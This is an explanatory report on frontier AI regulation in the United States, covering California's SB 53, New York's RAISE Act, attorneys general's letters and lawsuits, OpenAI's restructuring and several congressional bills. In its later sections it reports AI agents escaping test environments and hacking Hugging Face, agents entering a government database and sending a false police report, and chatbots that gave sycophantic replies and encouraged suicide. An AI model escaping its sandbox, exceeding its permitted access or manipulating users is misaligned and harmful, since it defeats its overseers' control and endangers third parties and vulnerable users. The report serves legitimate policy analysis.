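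The laws differ most on whistleblowers, whom New York's final RAISE Act does not address. California forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In a lawsuit, once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep whatever protection California's general whistleblower law gives them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

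| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same |
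| Published safety framework | Large developers, reviewed yearly | Same, but "in detail" |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None |
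| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and pay the cost of oversight |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
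| Other fines | None | $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |
| First public summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $600 million in revenue in 2026. It exceeds both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer in California and, if the model operates there, in New York. At noon on 1 March 2027, its staff discover that they have lost control of the model and that someone has been injured as a result. This is a critical safety incident under both laws.

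The developer must send a report to New York by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. Each report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on 2 March.

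If the company says nothing, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, and New York's can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. The combined maximum of $2 million is a third of 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue. If the company also missed the 24-hour deadline, and the courts treated that as a separate violation in each state, the maximum would rise to $6 million. The actual amount would depend on how serious the violation was. The injured person could still sue under ordinary liability law but could not collect these penalties.

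Suppose the same company had revenue of $50 million. It would still be a frontier developer and would have to file the same incident reports by the same deadlines. However, the penalty clauses in both laws cover only large frontier developers, so the company would not be fined under either law for failing to report. It also would not need a safety framework, quarterly summaries or a New York registration, and its transparency report could leave out catastrophic risk. A state might be able to act under another law, such as a general law on unlawful business practices. In California, employees who worked on critical safety risks would still be protected if they disclosed the company's failure to report.

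California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test is an imperfect way to do this, because it can also spare a small company that may not be behind the frontier. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so a subsidiary of a rich company does not escape it, but an independent start-up with few sales can, even if it spends investors' money on a training run three times the threshold.

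### What the sponsors gave up

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a breach led to death or injury, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, that would be $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of computing clusters would also have had to check their customers' identities and be able to shut down resources used to train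 an advanced model.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk environment. SB 53, which he signed, has the same 10^26 threshold, and its requirements depend no more on where a model is deployed. The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 requires less.

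After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to put them into law. Wiener expanded the bill along these lines in July. Legislators then narrowed it after industry lobbying, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

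Two California State Assembly analyses show some of these later changes. Under the earlier version, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general, who could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, another department can only recommend that the legislature change the definition. Legislators also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. They broadened the law in one respect by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk, which had been more than 100 deaths.

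New York's bill was also stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. Earlier drafts also included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. The final act kept the 72-hour deadline and, unlike California's law, created an office that can write further rules. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, was running for Congress by the time Hochul signed it.

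California's legislators had already voted for SB 1047, so SB 53 is weak evidence that their concern about catastrophic risk grew in 2025. It is better evidence that the concern persisted despite the shift toward competition, and that it led to a law once the sponsors had dropped liability and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

### New duties or existing practice

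Before 2026, no state required a company to report that it had lost control of a frontier model. Companies had published safety policies but faced little legal risk for ignoring them. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, called mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

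Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) made a related argument in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by letting companies design their own safeguards and making them disclose evidence that officials can check. On this view, the law's demands are deliberately modest because the evidence should lead to better laws later.

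The legislators' own findings support the argument that the laws mostly codify what companies already did. Both statutes include a finding that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. A company can meet the transparency requirement with the system card (a technical report on a model) that it would have published anyway. Each company also writes the framework that binds it, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a demanding one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) added that compliance would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

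This criticism applies much more to the frameworks and transparency reports than to the rest of SB 53. The duty to report incidents to a government, the confidential summaries on internal use and the whistleblower protections all went beyond publishing a safety policy. Incident reports are probably the most valuable of these, because officials could learn from them about a failure that a company would prefer to hide. The legislators' late changes also mattered most for incident reporting.

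### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

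Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's government said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale. An earlier version of SB 53, before legislators limited some incidents to those that cause harm, might have covered the hack. Wiener said that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, SB 1047. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, though later ones might not be.

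In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. New York copied California's definition of an incident, so a hack like this one would probably go unreported there as well. New York's office could require such reports without waiting for the legislature if its power to consider additional reporting requirements extends that far.

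### Enforcement and later laws

No one appears to have been fined or sued under SB 53 by early December 2026. The closest action is an investigation of OpenAI by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement refers to monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is based on SB 53.

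Outsiders cannot yet judge how well companies have complied with the incident rules, because the companies' reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. A low number of reports could mean that little went wrong, that companies kept quiet, or that most failures fell below the reporting threshold. Singer and colleagues wrote that California would need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and strengthen its system for evaluating models.

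New York's new AI oversight office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September, and Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A binding kill-switch rule would restore something close to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). A week later, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

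California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Connecticut and Virginia already had similar frameworks. SB 53, however, does not require frontier developers to have an audit.

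On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act also protects whistleblowers, which New York's final act does not. The Illinois law is stronger evidence of growing concern than SB 53, because legislators in a third state chose to go beyond the compromises in California and New York.

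Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimated California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. Levi and colleagues saw the Illinois law as part of a "patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that the three states had in effect created a national standard, since companies will offer the same models everywhere. California's and New York's shared definitions support that view, although companies must still track different reporting deadlines. Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, unless Congress overrides them first.

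## How state attorneys general put pressure on AI companies

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, could use existing laws to put pressure on AI companies, while California and New York had to pass new laws before they could impose requirements on frontier developers. Attorneys general enforce general laws that apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses. Because voters elect most of them, they also have reason to act on what worries the public.

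State attorneys general mainly use consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. They can ask a court to stop a practice, fine the company and make it repay customers, and they can demand documents before suing. In August 2025 Ken Paxton of Texas opened investigations of Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI, which he suspected of misleading children with AI-generated mental health services, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Attorneys general also supervise charities, which mattered because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Their joint letters have no legal force, but they make it hard for a company to claim later that it did not know of a problem, and the signatures show how many states might sue.

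The attorneys general opposed the moratorium even though it exempted laws that apply regardless of technology, and so would probably have left most of these powers intact.

### The letters of 2025

On 16 May, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and 39 other attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, 2025). The Senate removed it six weeks later, though many others had also lobbied against it.

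On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI businesses, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI, after learning from internal documents that Meta had approved chatbots engaging in romantic roleplay with children as young as eight. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) lists the recipients. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025), the group was led by two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, and two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina.

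The attorneys general demanded safeguards against sexualising children and admitted that governments had acted too slowly on social media. In the closing lines of their letter, which the Louisiana Attorney General published, they wished the companies "success in the race for AI dominance" but added that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". Like the 17 Republican governors, they supported the race but objected to a particular harm.

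In November, Jackson and Derek Brown, Utah's Republican attorney general, formed a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft, both of which had received the August letter. It was to identify new problems and develop "basic safeguards" for developers, with an emphasis on protecting children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). Jackson said Congress had not put basic protections in place and the states could not wait, the Utah Attorney General reported. But any safeguards would be voluntary, according to Particle.news' *Utah, North Carolina AGs Launch Bipartisan AI Task Force*.

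Twelve days later the attorneys general returned to preemption, opposing a federal ban on state AI laws that House leaders wanted to add to the defence bill. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) lists 36 signatories, though Connecticut put the number at 37. The attorneys general cited scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with children and older people, and offered to work with Congress on federal rules. Congress left the ban out of the bill, but Trump then issued his December order against state AI laws.

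In 2025, Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, published a letter from 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The attorneys general wanted better quality control and protection for vulnerable users, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They objected to "delusional" outputs and to "sycophantic" ones, which are geared to winning the user's approval at the expense of everything else. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reported that they linked chatbots to a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicides of two teenagers.

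The December letter backed its call for safety with legal arguments. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explained that the attorneys general classed such outputs as "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. They also cited companies' existing duties to warn customers of risks and not to sell defective products. According to the Connecticut news site Inside Investigator, they raised the possibility of criminal as well as civil cases.

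Sycophancy also interests AI safety researchers, because it shows that training a model to win approval can produce behaviour its developer did not want. The attorneys general were concerned with its effects on users. The number of signatories stayed between 36 and 44 from May to December, so the letters are evidence of broad concern in both parties but not of growing concern.

### The Raine case

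Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself. His father, Matthew Raine, testified on 16 September before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Unlike warnings about future models, hearings like this gave legislators an identifiable victim.

The family sued a day after the 44 attorneys general wrote to the companies, so the lawsuit did not prompt that letter. The lawsuit had more influence on Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, both Democrats, who were already reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans. On 5 September they told the company in a letter that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". According to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, they added that OpenAI's charitable mission required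 it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later planned to free its for-profit business from the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of the plan in October 2024.

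Jennings's authority came from Delaware law, under which the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta relied on a California statute that makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. Neither had to find an injured customer or prove that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

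In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. But under pressure from both attorneys general, the company agreed that year to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In late October both offices agreed not to object to the revised plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these conditions:

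- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
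- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

The second condition is unusually strong, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires directors to disregard profit when they decide what is safe. The condition applies to all safety and security issues, so it covers loss of control as well as harm to a child.

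The other conditions are weaker than they look. The committee's powers date from September 2024, so the agreement mostly preserved an existing arrangement. The agreement does not define a danger that would oblige the committee to act, and Bonta cannot order a halt himself. The notice period gives him time to go to court but no veto. Although teenagers' deaths had prompted the September letter, the only condition that mentions teenagers is a promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to them and others.

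Critics of the deal focused on the independence of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

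Bell's coalition of more than 60 nonprofits had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, as Blue Cross of California did in the 1990s when it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Instead, OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control of the company and a stake of about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion. A separate charity would have had more independence to protect the money, but no power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

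A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the deal, found that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, which met the agreement's terms about six weeks before the deadline. The critics overstated the agreement when they wrote that it required OpenAI to staff the safety committee properly. It requires the company to provide resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what those are if the two disagree.

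The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, but it could not have intervened in time to stop the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. According to Bonta, OpenAI learned that its agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told the company, days after the attack.

### From letters to lawsuits

In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including minors, health data, user engagement and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The coalition had 42 members, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The timing gave the attorneys general leverage, since a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to tell investors about serious legal risks.

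Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI the same month. On 14 October eight more followed: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarised the main accusation as being that OpenAI falsely claimed, especially to parents, that its product was safe, when it encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that all the attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans. They sued while a Republican president was trying to protect the AI industry from the states. Because the suits relied on general consumer law, Trump's task force had no state AI law to challenge.

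Oregon joined on 17 November with a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI, also over harm to children, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported that the state wanted stronger safeguards too.

The states modeled their approach on a social media case. In August 2026, Meta settled claims that it had harmed young users, after a campaign that Newsroom America valued at $942 million. Forty-two attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than had sued OpenAI by November 2026. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many rivals lacked, including parental controls and, since August, a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

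### Consumer law and catastrophic risk

Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, was the first major test of whether these tools could be used to address loss of control of AI. He accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", a plainer statement of catastrophic risk than any in the attorneys general's 2025 letters.

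Bonta relied on two older laws instead of SB 53, whose reporting threshold the Hugging Face hack had not met. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27.

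When attorneys general rely on deception claims, a company that has promised the public less has less to answer for. Laws that require developers to publish their safety practices partly solve this problem, because they give attorneys general statements whose accuracy they can check.

The other law, on public nuisance, lets the state act against interference with rights that a community shares. It suits catastrophic risk better because a court can order a company to end a continuing danger before it causes a catastrophe. Bonta argues that people with computers connected to the internet should not have to bear the cost of defending them against OpenAI's experiments. He will have to persuade a judge that the testing itself threatens the public, not just that one test went wrong.

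A court order would matter more than the fines. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so if a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum total would be $400,000. The total could be much higher if the judge counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

An attorney general also needs evidence that only the company has. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta complains OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", redacted messages and other public material. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and has strengthened its safeguards. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified,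 according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Public Citizen, Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want a court order, not damages. No court has yet ruled on whether consumer law can govern how a company tests an unreleased model.

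## Bipartisan bills on advanced AI in Congress

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed California's SB 53, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a federal bill on the same class of models. Hawley had spoken at NatCon that month about jobs, children and the power of technology companies. The bill also dealt with loss of control and superintelligence. A year later the two senators were still asking for a vote on it.

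### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. The bill has no revenue test, so a start-up with few sales would have the same duties as Google. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to begin a training run. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

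The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists with security clearances. Its staff would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", with testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies acting as attackers. The department would also arrange independent assessments where feasible, and would give each developer a formal report on the risks found.

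Every covered developer would have to take part in the federal programme and, if asked, hand over its system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and releasing a model's weights for anyone to download would count as deployment. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The hypothetical company with $600 million in annual revenue faced a combined maximum of $2 million for one violation of California's and New York's reporting rules. If it deployed a model for 30 days without taking part in the federal programme, it would owe at least $30 million, or 5 per cent of its annual revenue.

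However, the bill sets no standard that a model must pass. A developer could hand over everything, receive a report that its model deceives its operators, and release the model anyway. The department might try to delay a release by arguing that a company had not "participated" until the tests were finished, but the text does not clearly give it that power. The bill would mainly use legal force to collect evidence, and Hawley and Blumenthal wanted that evidence to guide later rules. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, possibly including licensing and monitoring of AI hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

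A company might reasonably object to giving the government its model weights, since each extra copy gives foreign intelligence services another chance to steal them. The bill's supporters could answer that voluntary testing lets a company withhold whatever it likes, including the models it is most worried about.

### How the bill defines superintelligence and loss of control

The bill defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. The requirement to match or exceed humans is easier to meet than the usual definition of superintelligence, since many researchers would call a system that only matched people at most tasks AGI.

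The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is even broader. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough to meet it. These include subverting a shutdown mechanism and pursuing goals that the designers did not intend, but also behaving "contrary to its instruction" and operating beyond its intended scope. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that ignores a request to answer in French. This would be a serious fault in a law that punished companies for each incident, but it does less harm here because officials would use the definition to decide what to test for. California's legislators chose a much narrower definition, which later failed to cover the Hugging Face hack.

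Adverse incidents also include "scheming", in which a system hides its abilities or aims from its operators, and threats to critical infrastructure. Hawley and Blumenthal also listed significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". A populist worried about jobs could therefore support the bill for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

The department would have to advise Congress on whether AI could escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Republican senators rarely write bills that raise the possibility of nationalising an American industry. The provision is good evidence that at least one of the moratorium's opponents also cared about catastrophic risk, although he had said little about it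 when he spoke about children and work.

### Liability, children and whistleblowers

Hawley also sponsored bills on more immediate harms. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. Injured people and the federal and state attorneys general could sue a system's developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. Parents like Adam Raine's would no longer have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so larger potential losses may not deter it further.

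In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act with three other senators. It would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship or romance) for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to provide a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from children or encourages suicide.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill, which is relevant to both near and distant harms, would protect employees and contractors who report a security flaw in an AI system or a danger to public safety that their employer has failed to address. It covers a wider group than California protects, which could matter a good deal because regulators struggle to get evidence from inside AI companies.

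Bipartisan concern in Congress about catastrophic risk predated these bills. In December 2024, weeks before he retired, the Utah Republican Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with four colleagues. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models' safeguards against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its title suggests that the sponsors already expected to have to present safety as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI.

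Ted Cruz took the opposite approach in his SANDBOX Act of September 2025, which would let AI companies ask the White House's science office for exemptions from federal rules that held up their products. Applicants would have to explain how they would limit the risks. An exemption would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Since hardly any federal rules covered frontier models, the bill would mostly have affected rules for particular industries, such as medicine or finance. The bill also mattered to Hawley and Blumenthal because Cruz chaired the committee that received theirs.

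| Bill | Main sponsors | Harm addressed | Mechanism | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney, Moran (R); Reed, Hassan (D); King (independent) | Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats | Federal review of frontier models' safeguards | Introduced December 2024; expired January 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley (R); Coons, Klobuchar, Schatz (D) | Dangers that companies conceal | Ban on retaliation | Introduced May 2025; similar protections in the June 2026 House draft |
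| SANDBOX Act | Cruz (R) | Delay caused by regulation | Temporary exemptions from federal rules | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R); Blumenthal (D) | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, jobs | Compulsory testing | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D); Hawley (R) | Injury by AI products | Product liability | Introduced September 2025 |
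| GUARD Act | Hawley, Britt (R); Blumenthal, Warner, Murphy (D) | Chatbots that harm minors | Ban on companions for minors; age checks; criminal penalties | Introduced October 2025; also a title in Blackburn's 2026 draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Catastrophic risk | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders; preemption | Referred to House committees, July 2026 |
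| Kill-switch bill | Lieu (D); Moran of Texas (R) | Loss of control | Shutdown mechanism; federal power to order its use | Awaiting floor action, September 2026 |

A long 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office reuses some of these ideas. It contains a title on the GUARD Act and another that sets up an advanced AI evaluation programme, with section headings almost identical to those in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

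### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in return, impose federal duties on frontier developers, including audits. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, including one to establish CAISI, the federal testing centre, permanently in law.

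Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the bargain at first, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bargain's preemption of state laws reached well beyond frontier safety, and Trahan's own office said it would override a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a Democratic Party split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping regulation.

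Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill regulates. That addressed the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which then backed the bill, according to Representative Trahan's office.

The sponsors' rewrite won over a critic by leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states while still overriding state rules on catastrophic risks. This partly supports Hashim's view that a moratorium covering only extreme risks would have passed. But Hashim was discussing a moratorium that put nothing in place of the state rules, while the FRONTIER Act would replace them with federal rules that are stricter in several ways.

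### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California and New York. Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, measured with their affiliates, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
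- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An independent auditor must check its compliance every year.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safeguards continuously.

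The spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws. A start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in spending would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not in California, where a large developer must have more than $500 million in revenue in one year. A start-up with the same spending but no product to sell would not be in the upper tier of either law.

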